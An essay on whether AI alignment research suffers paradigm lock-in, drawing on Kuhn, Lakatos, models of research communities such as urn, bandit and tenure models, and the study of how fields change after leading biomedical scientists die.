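# Paradigm lock-in in AI alignment research, and what has reopened narrowed fields elsewhere

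## What is paradigm lock-in, and how would one recognise it?

Paradigm lock-in occurs when a research field keeps to one set of problems and methods because changing them is difficult or unrewarded, whatever the merits of the work. Critics have said this of sciences as different as aerodynamics and statistics, and some researchers now say it of AI alignment research, the young field that tries to get artificial intelligence to do what people intend. The claim is hard to judge because scientists also agree on an approach when it works, and the two kinds of agreement can look much the same from outside.

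Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend and avoid serious unintended harm. This is difficult because developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, but a model that behaves well in training may behave badly elsewhere. A few writers took up the problem around 2000, and their work was mostly theoretical because they had no advanced AI to experiment on. Experimental work at companies and universities began to grow quickly only in the second half of the 2010s, so alignment is roughly ten years old as an experimental field.

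Approaches to AI alignment differ widely. Post-training with human feedback takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further on people's judgements of which answers are better. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, including when it has a chance to misbehave. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot check unaided, for instance by using other AI systems as assistants. Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents, goals and reasoning are, before or apart from work on current models. Researchers dispute whether the field is still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has yet to agree on its basics.

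### Why scientists commit to a paradigm

The concept of a paradigm used here comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In his sense, a paradigm starts with a piece of research, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is impressive enough to draw people away from rival schools and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. A shared stock of problems, methods and model solutions grows around it, which students learn and researchers then take for granted. Kuhn called research done on this basis "normal science". Most of it is what he called mop-up work, such as measuring a constant more exactly or extending the theory to a case its founder did not address.

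Kuhn did not mean this as a complaint. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as there were notable experimenters. One school treated attraction as the basic phenomenon and put off studying conduction. Another thought of electricity as a fluid and had trouble explaining some attractions and repulsions. Then Benjamin Franklin's theory accounted for nearly all the known effects, and most of the arguing over foundations stopped. Electricians could now pick a few phenomena, build special instruments for them and study them in detail. By Kuhn's account, their research became more effective as it became narrower, and they solved problems that nobody would have attempted without a shared commitment to the theory.

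Kuhn also argued that scientists have good reason to be stubborn about a theory. Researchers notice an anomaly, a result that does not fit the theory, only if they know precisely what to expect, and a community that dropped its theory at every anomaly would never develop such precise expectations. When serious anomalies remain unexplained for long enough, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, versions of the theory multiply, and the field enters a crisis that may end in a new paradigm. Kuhn thought normal science had a built-in mechanism that relaxes the restrictions on research once the paradigm stops working.

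Lock-in occurs when the device fails or works very late. Kuhn's history is less reassuring about this than it seems, because his main cases are revolutions that happened, and a field that stayed stuck would have given him no revolution to study.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Kuhn had made scientific change look like religious conversion, and he wanted a standard for judging it. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) proposes judging a whole research programme, which is a series of theories with a "hard core" of claims that its researchers refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. For example, if a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and checks for distortion by the atmosphere or looks for an undiscovered planet.

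Researchers in every programme protect it like this. Lakatos judges a programme by what the adjustments add, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos* sets out his two tests. Each new version of the theory must predict something that neither the old version nor any rival predicted, and at least some of those predictions must come true. A programme that passes both tests is progressive, as Newton's was. In the standard illustration, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it came back on schedule after both men had died. A programme is degenerating when its members only patch the theory to fit known results, or when its new predictions keep failing.

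### Lock-in and justified convergence

Railways give a clear example of lock-in. According to *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, new lines have nearly always adopted the gauge (the distance between the rails) of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured another. A better gauge is not much use if trains cannot continue onto the next line. Nearly all railways also use steel rails, but they do so because steel outlasts the iron it replaced. If a better metal became available at the right price, a railway could switch to it even if the connecting lines did not.

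Agreement on steel is justified convergence, because it rests on evidence and evidence could also undo it. Something other than evidence holds the agreement on gauge in place, so it would be lock-in even if the common gauge happened to be the best one. A locked-in field may therefore well be right, by luck or because its researchers chose well long ago. The philosopher Boaz Miller makes a similar distinction for scientific consensus in *When is consensus knowledge based?*. Researchers can come to agree because they share a bias or a common enemy, and he argues that their agreement probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it.

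Economists, who took up the term after Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies, often mean something stricter. An article on path dependence at FindLaw reserves "lock-in" for cases where a superior alternative exists, people know of it, and switching to it would not cost much. This standard is demanding even for keyboards and railways, and it is nearly unusable in research because nobody knows how good an approach would have been if people had spent twenty years on it.

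Mohamed Mabrok's *The Local Minimum Trap* (2026), the most direct recent statement of the idea, has the same problem. It assigns every possible scientific framework a cost, which is higher if the framework fails to predict more phenomena, is harder to calculate with or is more obscure. Science improves by small steps, so it can settle on a framework that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better. But nobody can compute the cost of a framework that nobody has built, and Mabrok argues from historical cases, without measurements. His list of institutional causes is more useful here, because an outsider can look for signs of them. Peer reviewers judge by the standards of existing methods, and students spend years mastering those methods. Funders want early results, which established methods supply more easily, and prestige goes to people who solve recognised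 problems.

### Five signs and their innocent explanations

If a field were locked in, one would expect to observe some or all of the following:

1. Most of the work and money goes to a few topics.
2. A few people train most of the newcomers.
3. Outsiders seldom enter.
4. Researchers keep to an approach after poor results.
5. Disagreeing with the prevailing approach costs people funding, posts or standing.

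None of these is proof, and each can appear in a field that is doing fine.

Concentration is the easiest sign to measure, but it may also be the easiest to misread, because it can have causes other than lock-in. The electricians concentrated after Franklin because they could use his theory to choose which experiments were worth doing. A small field may also have few funders simply because few people care about its subject yet. The degree of concentration still matters. Lakatos held, against Kuhn, that science normally contains several competing programmes, so on his view a field whose main programme had no live rival would be unusual and worth a closer look.

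Training by a few people looks more worrying, but it need not indicate lock-in, because in a new field only a few people know enough to teach. Kuhn wrote that students accept theories on the authority of teacher and textbook, and that those who learn from the same models seldom disagree later about fundamentals. Mabrok adds that years spent on one set of techniques make a researcher reluctant to move even to a better set. All of this is also true of healthy physics and chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn regarded instilling commitment as a key part of any scientific training, because normal science cannot succeed without it.

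Outsiders can have something to offer a field. Mabrok retells the case of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who proposed in 1894 that circulating air explains the lift on a wing. The mathematical physicists at Cambridge dismissed him, partly because he lacked elite academic credentials, and the British later accepted a circulation theory from Germany. But a field may have few outside contributors simply because advanced work is hard to get into. Any interested person could read Franklin's book on electricity, but by the end of the century a layman needed electrical research translated. Years of preparation and expensive equipment keep people out of a field even when nobody wants to exclude them. Some outsiders may also have looked at a field, found nothing they could improve, and left.

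Penalties for disagreement are harder still to interpret, because science is supposed to penalise some opinions. Kuhn observed that when a new paradigm wins, the profession ignores the work of those who cling to the old one. Jean-Antoine Nollet, once the most influential electrical researcher on the Continent, ended up nearly the last member of his school, but Franklin's rival theory did explain more. Lakatos went further and thought that journals should refuse papers from degenerating research programmes and that foundations should refuse them money. So a dissenter may lack a grant because the field is closed or because the proposal was bad, and the refusal letter probably won't show which.

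Persisting with a theory after poor results can also be reasonable. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, his theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit nearest the earth. A few people suggested changing the law of gravitation, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was correct and that mathematicians had applied it wrongly, so it had been right to keep it. Researchers may also persist because they have no alternative. Kuhn believed that scientists never abandon a paradigm until another candidate is available, and that doing so would mean giving up science.

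### Why persistence after poor results tells the most

Even so, persistence separates lock-in from justified convergence better than the other four signs do. A sign is informative only if it turns up more often in one case than in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten locked-in fields put most of their money into a few topics, and so do nine in ten healthy mature fields. Finding concentrated funding would then not change the odds of lock-in. Narrow training and high barriers to entry have much the same problem, because they describe how a field looks once people agree, and people can agree for good reasons.

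Justified convergence is, by definition, agreement that evidence could undo, which can only be tested when unwelcome evidence arrives. Persistence despite bad results is the only sign of lock-in that necessarily involves such evidence. If researchers start to shift their efforts after bad results, that supports justified convergence. If they don't, and neither patience nor a lack of alternatives explains why, lock-in becomes the more likely explanation.

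Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival had overtaken it, provided they did not deny its poor record. Playing a risky game is rational, he wrote, and "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk." Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. It is more informative to check whether researchers named in advance a result that would count against their approach, whether they reported that result plainly when it came, and whether the repaired approach went on to predict anything new.

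Lakatos's critic Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard with no time limit has no practical force, since a declining programme may always be about to recover. Some programmes do recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, judged that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores had risen enormously between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and this put the environmental programme ahead. Feyerabend's objection is serious for anyone who wants a rule for when to abandon a programme. It is less serious for a diagnosis of lock-in, which is a claim about why people stay and leaves open whether they should.

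Lakatos's honesty test can identify researchers who fool themselves, but it misses a field where everyone privately admits that the approach is going badly and continues because grants fund it. This is the purest form of lock-in. Detecting it requires looking at where new students and money go in the years after a bad result, and whether any rival approach gets a share.

The sign also depends on having results that could go badly, and some approaches produce more of these than others. An alignment technique can fail a test in an afternoon, but researchers may work on a new mathematical definition of an agent for years without getting a result that would count as failure. A clean record therefore means much less for that kind of work.

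## How can careful researchers stay with a poor approach?

A field can settle on a poor approach even when its researchers are careful. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of research in which each person behaves sensibly, or nearly so, and the group still goes wrong. These models leave out most of what happens in real science, so they cannot prove that any particular field is locked in, but they are useful for working out how large a cause has to be before it matters.

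### Early luck

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) modelled people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can give one technology an early lead, which makes it improve faster and attract still more users. The economy may end up with the inferior technology, and Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily change that. Research has similar feedback, because a popular approach has better software, more worked examples and more supervisors who can teach it. A newcomer therefore has good reason to join it even if it is no better than its rival.

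An urn process, which is simpler than Arthur's own model, illustrates how much early luck can matter. Suppose two approaches are equally good and one researcher works on each. Newcomers arrive one at a time, and each joins an approach with a probability equal to its current share of the field. The first newcomer is equally likely to join either. If she joins approach A, it has two of the three researchers, so the next newcomer joins A with probability 2/3. The chance that both join A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both join B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one joining each. The possible splits remain equally likely however many people arrive, so after a hundred newcomers, each number who could have joined A, from 0 to 100, has a 1 in 101 chance.

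In the long run, A's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. There is therefore a 20% chance, 10% for each approach, that one ends up with more than 90% of the field even though neither is better. Someone who saw only the final shares might well think the evidence had favored the larger one.

Chance matters most in the first few arrivals. If ten researchers had started on each approach instead of one, the chance of such a lopsided outcome would be less than one in 100,000. The outcome also depends on how strongly newcomers favor the larger approach. If they join in proportion to the number of researchers already on each approach, the smaller one always keeps some share. If they join in proportion to the square of that number, one approach eventually gets every newcomer, which is closer to what Arthur meant by lock-in.

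Real students look at evidence, unlike the newcomers in the urn model, but people can go wrong together even when they use all the evidence they have. Kevin Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose the fourth person draws two blues and a red after hearing three people say "red". She knows that the first speaker drew at least two reds, so their two draws together are either even or favour red, and the second announcement adds a little more weight to red. Her best guess is therefore "red", despite her own draw. Everyone after her reasons in the same way, so even if later draws are mostly blue, the group never finds out.

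In what economists call an information cascade, people follow earlier announcements instead of their own evidence. Groups in laboratory experiments also waste much of what their members know, although some participants rely on their own evidence anyway, which helps the people after them. A cascade can break if someone gets evidence strong enough to outweigh all the earlier announcements. A student choosing a research topic is in a somewhat similar position, because it is easier to find out what established researchers work on than what they privately doubt.

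### Bad luck that everyone hears about

Researchers publish results as well as choosing topics, and one might expect this to solve the problem. In some conditions it makes things worse.

Suppose everyone knows that approach A succeeds 50% of the time. Approach B is new and succeeds 55% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. The researchers try B and all drop it if its observed success rate is below 50%. If they decide after 10 trials, they drop B whenever it has succeeded four times or fewer, which happens about 26% of the time. If they wait for 100 trials, they drop it about 13% of the time, and if they wait for 1,000, less than 0.1% of the time. The mistake is permanent because researchers working on A learn nothing more about B.

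Suppose ten laboratories run 10 trials each. If they pool their 100 trials and decide together, they have a 13% chance of giving up B. If each laboratory goes by its own results, each has a 26% chance of giving up B, but the chance that all ten do is less than two in a million. At least one will almost certainly continue with B, and if the laboratories talk to each other a little, its later results can give the others reason to return. Each laboratory's judgement is worse when it works alone, but the field is much less likely to abandon the better approach.

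Economists call choices of this kind bandit problems, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because a player learns about a machine only by playing it. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) applies a bandit model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to scientists. In his opening example, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each pursues the treatment she thinks better, so only the last two try the new one. It is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, each with probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. After all four share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, even the most optimistic drops from 0.66 to 0.46, and everyone returns to the old treatment for good. If she had known only her own result,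 she would have been at 0.56 and would have tried again. When the new treatment is better, two such results turn up together 16% of the time.

Zollman then simulated larger groups 10,000 times each. In some groups every researcher saw everyone's results, and in others each saw only those of two neighbours. The groups with fewer links found the better treatment more often but took much longer. He also tested every possible network of six people. Four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two.

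The result depends heavily on the numbers Zollman chose. His treatments were almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model over a much wider range of values. With ten researchers making 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage of fewer links fell below 2% when the better treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and sparse groups 100%, but the sparse groups needed 1,977 rounds on average and the connected ones only 20.

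So keeping researchers apart helps only in a small field that collects little data at a time and compares approaches of nearly equal merit. With a five-point gap, as in the example of A and B, the danger comes almost entirely from having so few trials. Rosenstock and colleagues add that nobody knows which real communities resemble which version of the model, and they became less confident that the effect often occurs in practice. Zollman now writes that the value of diversity depends critically on how hard the problem is. Several experiments give some support for the effect on hard problems. People searching for good solutions did better as a group when they saw less of each other's work, because they tried more different things.

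Even where a field is in real danger of settling too early, there are better remedies than withholding data from researchers. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a field can use all its data and still avoid this danger if some members stubbornly keep testing the less promising approach, or if everyone agrees to collect more data before dropping anything. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers who often try the other option do better with more communication. But exploring puts the individual at a disadvantage even though it helps the group, so researchers left to themselves may do too little of it.

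Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five influences on premature agreement, including community size and the strength of people's initial beliefs. They found that cutting communication is only one of the ways to make a group more accurate, and that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* reports that cautious decision-making does not always make much difference in simulations where scientists exchange arguments for and against theories. The idea that has held up best is that researchers need to disagree for a while, whatever the means.

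What researchers tell each other also affects whether they stay with a poor approach. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates scientists comparing two historical theories of burning. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning material loses mass because it releases a substance. The oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass because it takes up oxygen. In the simulation, the material gained mass. Half the scientists measured the gas taken up and half measured the change in mass. When the scientists shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

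This result is compatible with the marble game, where hearing other people's opinions did the harm. A player who says "red" does not reveal how strong her evidence was, but these scientists passed on their degree of support. They also had both theories from the start, so we can learn little from the simulation about a field in which nobody has thought of the better theory yet.

### Copying what looks successful

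The researchers in Zollman's model may be unlucky, but they can recognize a success. In many fields, researchers can't be as sure that a theory has succeeded, because they can judge it only against the data they happen to have.

Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, studied this question with 2,301 simulations. The simulated scientists run experiments in an artificial world, fit small neural networks to the results as theories, and can then copy parts of each other's theories. They can see how well a theory fits data already collected, but only Louis and Dubova can check it against the whole artificial world. The scientists overrated their theories even when they copied nobody. When they strongly preferred to copy whoever seemed most successful, they overrated their theories even more, and those working on the same subject made more similar predictions.

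Copying reduced the typical error among the worst quarter of theories, from 168 when scientists had no preference for apparent success to 114 when they strongly preferred it. But it also raised the typical error among the best theories from 68 to 88, even in groups that were good at recognising quality. A field that copies its apparent successes would therefore have fewer terrible theories and fewer excellent ones, while appearing to improve by its own measures. The effect may be smaller in practice, because these scientists grade theories on the same data they fitted them to, a mistake real scientists can avoid by testing on fresh data.

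### Weak tests and loyal seniors

Unlike the models so far, *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) assumes that researchers never change their minds, so a field changes only through whom it promotes. The paper responds to Milton Friedman, who argued that scarce experimental evidence slows the weeding out of false theories in the social sciences but does not prevent it.

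Their model has two paradigms, called Better and Worse, and nobody knows which is which. Senior scientists train students in their own paradigm. For each student, one randomly chosen senior scientist then decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post. Those who get tenure train students of their own, and the rest leave. A paradigm therefore spreads when its students get tenure at a higher rate than the other paradigm's.

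Three numbers describe the decision:

- α is the chance that an unbiased judge rejects a Better candidate.
- Power is the chance that an unbiased judge rejects a Worse candidate. It exceeds α, since Worse candidates produce poorer research on average.
- ε is the bias. A judge from the other camp raises a Better candidate's chance of rejection by the proportion ε, and a judge from her own camp lowers it by the same proportion. A Worse candidate's chance of acceptance goes up with a friendly judge and down with a hostile one in the same way.

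The false paradigm takes over if two conditions hold. First, power must be low:

power < α + ε/(1 + ε)

Second, the Better paradigm must start with a share of senior posts below a threshold σ\*. Writing β for 1 − power, the threshold is:

σ\* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β) × ε)]

Suppose that unbiased judges would reject 50% of Better candidates and 60% of Worse ones, and that the bias is 20%. Without the bias, 50% of Better candidates and 40% of Worse ones would get tenure, so the Better paradigm would win in the end, as Friedman expected. With the bias, power would have to be about 67% to guarantee this, rather than 60%. If the Better paradigm holds 10% of senior posts, which is below the threshold σ\* of 22%, nine judges in ten belong to the other camp, and its candidates succeed 42% of the time against 46% for their rivals. Its share then falls, so its next candidates face even more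 judges from the other camp.

The Worse paradigm wins in this example because it has more judges, even though both camps are equally biased. But a fairly small improvement in the evidence can reverse the decline. With these numbers, this would happen if unbiased judges rejected 64% of Worse candidates instead of 60%.

Power can be low because nobody has a good test. Akerlof and Michaillat give the example of astronomy after Copernicus, whose theory that the earth goes round the sun won few converts for almost a century. Belief in it spread quickly only after Galileo used telescopes to make observations that the old system could hardly explain.

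Power can also be low because good tests have no influence on promotion. In 1961 George Crile published figures showing that radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, prevented no more deaths than much smaller operations. In 1968 it still made up 86% of breast cancer surgery. A randomised trial confirmed Crile's findings in 1981. Trainees became breast cancer surgeons by showing that they could perform the operation, so Crile's figures had no effect on who joined the profession.

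These cases fit the model, but Akerlof and Michaillat chose them as illustrations and did not measure anyone's bias. Within the model, their conclusion is fairly robust. It holds when a committee replaces the single judge, and even when Better scientists train more students. The assumption that nobody changes sides is harder to accept. If enough senior scientists respond to evidence, a field could abandon a poor approach long before its promotion system changed.

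### When the pursuit of credit helps

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that ambition can help with this problem, though it might seem likely to make it worse. He imagined that the evidence gave phlogiston theory a 51% chance of being right and Lavoisier's new chemistry 49%, until an experiment at noon on 23 April 1787 reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the likelier theory, the whole profession would change sides as soon as the news arrived. Both before and after noon, nobody would be working on a theory with a 49% chance of being right, so the profession would do better to divide its chemists between the two.

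Researchers who want credit may divide themselves among methods without meaning to hedge. Suppose thirty chemists can each use method A, which has a 60% chance of working, or method B, which has a 30% chance. If a method works, one of its users gets all the credit, and each user is equally likely to get it. If all thirty choose A, each has a 2% chance of credit. The first chemist to switch to B has a 30% chance. Others follow until twenty are on A and ten are on B, when everyone has a 3% chance and nobody gains by switching. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works has risen from 60% to 72%.

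Michael Strevens used this kind of reasoning in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that the rule suits science because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. The incentive to spread out is also fairly robust. If reviewers gave only half credit for success with B, six of the thirty chemists would still work on it.

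It breaks down if B needs many people before it can work at all. Suppose B has no chance with fewer than ten chemists. The first to leave A would get nothing, so all thirty stay, even though everyone would have a better chance of credit if ten of them moved together. The increasing returns that Arthur studied lock the chemists into A even though they know the odds perfectly well.

Kitcher and Strevens assume that scientists know how many people are working on each project and how likely it is to succeed, but real researchers rarely know the odds of success. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon changed the behaviour of these models by slightly weakening two key assumptions. He concludes that the models cannot support the claim that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour. Felipe Romero, in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), objects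 that the rule also discourages scientists from repeating each other's work. This is a serious problem if unlucky early results can lead a field to abandon a good approach, as they do in Zollman's model, because repeating the experiments is how the field would discover its mistake.

### What to measure

Strength of evidence is probably the most important quantity, because it affects nearly all of these models and, when high enough, makes a moderate hiring bias harmless. Assessing it would mean finding out how often a field's usual tests would reject an approach that does not work, and how often they would wrongly reject one that does. It also matters whether anyone's career depends on the answer.

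Researchers can estimate hiring bias by comparing how judges from each camp assess similar candidates. In the tenure example, candidates from the Better camp fail 40% of the time when their own side judges them and 60% of the time when the other side does. The bias is the difference between these rates divided by their sum, or 0.2. The same method could work for grants or journal papers, but judges would have to be assigned more or less at random. Otherwise, one camp's judges might see stronger submissions than the other's.

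Communication is harder to measure with a single number. Counting links between researchers is a start, but the bandit models are a reason to look also at how many groups drop an approach because of the same discouraging report, and whether anyone repeats the work first.

Researchers who switch approaches may spend years retraining and write fewer papers in the meantime. A rival approach may also need many people before it can produce anything. In that case, paying for one person's retraining will achieve very little, and a funder would have to move a whole team at once. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, makes the more general point that a good spread of researchers across rival methods depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on individual choices.

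## What happens to a field when a leading researcher dies?

In Akerlof and Michaillat's tenure model, scientists never change sides, and the physicist Max Planck believed something close to this about real scientists. He wrote in 1948 that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a generation grows up that already knows it, not because they are persuaded. People usually shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time" and call it Planck's principle.

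Planck's principle has held up poorly as a claim about age. In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond examined how quickly British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution after 1859. The few who still rejected it after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among the great majority who accepted it, age had nothing to do with how soon they did. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, mentions a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones. The principle doesn't fit Planck's own field well either. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) points out that established physicists soon took quantum theory seriously because a surprising experimental result had made it necessary.

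Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that old scientists hold young ones back. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* uses the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 and finds that younger researchers' papers build on new ideas more often, but that papers with a young first author and an experienced last author are the most likely to do so. Trying out a new idea early is also different from accepting a well-supported one late.

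### Comparing fields that lost a star with fields that did not

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied whether the death of a leading biomedical scientist changes who works in her field. They thought that resisting a theory as powerful as Darwin's for long would put any scientist at too great a disadvantage. But they thought a single eminent person might have more influence over ordinary research, where no result is decisive and people compete over which questions and methods matter.

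A leading researcher's death is useful for studying lock-in because it brings no new evidence about any theory. If researchers had agreed on an approach purely because of the evidence, most of them would probably carry on as before. But some might leave because the approach works less well without the person who was best at it.

The three economists started from 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the relevant American workforce. Scientists counted as elite if they had exceptional funding, citations or patents, belonged to the national academies, or had won a major early- or mid-career award. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. On average, they died at 61, having published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

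Azoulay and his coauthors also needed a definition of a field that did not depend on who cited or worked with whom, because a death might change both. They used PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, whose "related articles" function compares titles, abstracts and standard keywords. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was the last author on 12 papers in his last five years. The last author is normally the head of the laboratory. Each paper defines a subfield made up of the papers most similar to it. One, on how yeast forms spores, has 72 related papers.

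These subfields are tiny, averaging 76 papers when the star died. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star shared no papers. "Field" in this study therefore means something much narrower than immunology, or even yeast genetics.

The economists built 3,076 subfields around papers by the 452 stars who died. For comparison, they built another 31,142 in the same way around papers by 5,809 stars who were still alive. Each comparison paper appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, had a similar number of authors and citations, and was by a star of about the same age.

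They then applied difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output fell by 10% in subfields that had lost a star and by 17% in the others. The death would then be estimated to have raised output by about 8%, since 0.90 divided by 0.83 is 1.08. In the real data, activity also declined in both groups, after peaking about two years before the death (or the matching date), so the growth that the study reports is mostly a slower decline than expected without the death.

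### Fewer papers by collaborators, more by everyone else

Azoulay and colleagues define a collaborator as anyone who had ever written a paper with the star, and they exclude the star's own papers. After the death, collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators also received 23% fewer NIH grants, and everyone else received 12% more.

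The 20.7% fall in collaborators' output had a smaller effect on the subfields than the 8.6% rise because it applied to far fewer papers. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the earlier papers, so the fall reduced a subfield's output by roughly 2%. The 8.6% rise applied to nearly all the rest and added almost 8%. The study's estimate of the net effect is a rise of 5.2%, although its margin of error just includes zero.

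The influx was modest in absolute terms. Non-collaborators published about 3.3 papers a year in the average subfield, so an 8.6% increase is one extra paper every three or four years. The average star had about seven subfields, so each death led to perhaps two extra papers a year. The 8.6% (95% confidence interval about 2.5% to 15%) is an average over all the years after the death, not an annual growth rate. The effect did build gradually, and after five years the non-collaborators had fully made up for the collaborators' decline.

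The extra papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most cited 1% of their year rose by 37.7%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 61%. The rise was 26% for papers between the 95th and 99th percentiles and 13% for those between the 75th and 95th. Below the 75th percentile there was no clear change, and papers in the least cited quarter may have become slightly rarer. These percentages are converted from the coefficients *b* in the economists' model as 100 × (e^*b* − 1), so 37.7% corresponds to *b* = 0.320.

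Citations measure quality imperfectly, and a paper that brings ideas from one subfield into another may be cited in both. Still, if outsiders had been filling the gap with mediocre work, the citation pattern would have looked very different.

There are good reasons to think the deaths caused these changes. The two sets of subfields followed similar paths before a death and diverged only afterwards. Non-collaborators' output rose whether the star died suddenly or after a long illness, which might have given her time to groom successors. The estimated decline for collaborators is less stable. It shrinks if all of a star's subfields are treated as a single field, and a 2015 draft of the study, which PBS summarised, had put it at about 40%.

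### Who came in, and with what

The growth came mainly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's rivals. Most of these newcomers were established researchers from other parts of biomedicine, and the increase was especially large in papers by people who would later join the scientific elite.

The newcomers worked on topics close to the star's own. The number of papers most similar to her work rose by 12%, while the number of more distant ones hardly changed. But the newcomers drew on different material. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited some of its earlier work did not rise. The newcomers' references were also more recent. The number of papers that didn't cite the star rose by 16%, and the number that did rose by 8%.

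Azoulay and colleagues also used an index of disruption, which measures whether later papers that build on a piece of work still cite the work that came before it. If they don't, the newer work has probably replaced the older. The newcomers' papers did not score as especially disruptive. "It's not a revolution," Azoulay said in the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019). The economists describe many small revolutions, in which new ideas come to the fore without necessarily displacing the old ones.

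Later writers have often overstated the result. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), for example, cites the study as "empirically confirming Planck's claim". But Planck's claim was about opponents of a new truth, and nobody asked the newcomers whether they opposed the star's ideas. In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), Azoulay himself says he does not know whether they were turning against the star.

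The results by age also fit Planck poorly. Stars who died younger account for most of the effect, which was small and uncertain for older ones. If ageing scientists were the main obstacle to new ideas, the effect should be larger for older stars. But it was largest where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years before death, which suggests the field had stayed too long with one person's approach. Both findings could be true if fields are held in place by dominant figures of any age who have already had their best ideas.

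### Why hadn't they come earlier?

The evidence doesn't support the idea that stars kept outsiders away by rejecting their grant applications and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and only another three edited journals. Leaving out these six barely changes the overall result. Zollman told Undark that rejected authors find it "very comforting to imagine there's some evildoer behind the scenes."

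Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because challenging an eminent person looked like a bad use of their time. Scientists have more ideas than they can pursue, as Zollman says, so they may avoid one that would take a lot of effort to get accepted. A star can deter outsiders this way without doing anything, or even knowing they exist.

If this is right, fields should open more after the deaths of more eminent stars, and they did. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations and by 4% after the other deaths. When the economists ranked stars by NIH funding instead, the figures were 18% and 1%. Ranking them by number of papers or by share of the subfield gave gaps in the same direction. All but the funding gap are small enough to be chance, and the four measures overlap too much to count as four separate confirmations.

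These results also have other possible explanations. When a star with very large grants dies, more money is left for others, which could produce the funding result even if no one had felt deterred. Journal editors who received fewer papers from the star's group may also have accepted more from elsewhere, a possibility that Undark raises. The study contains no interviews, so it can't show whether the newcomers knew about the death.

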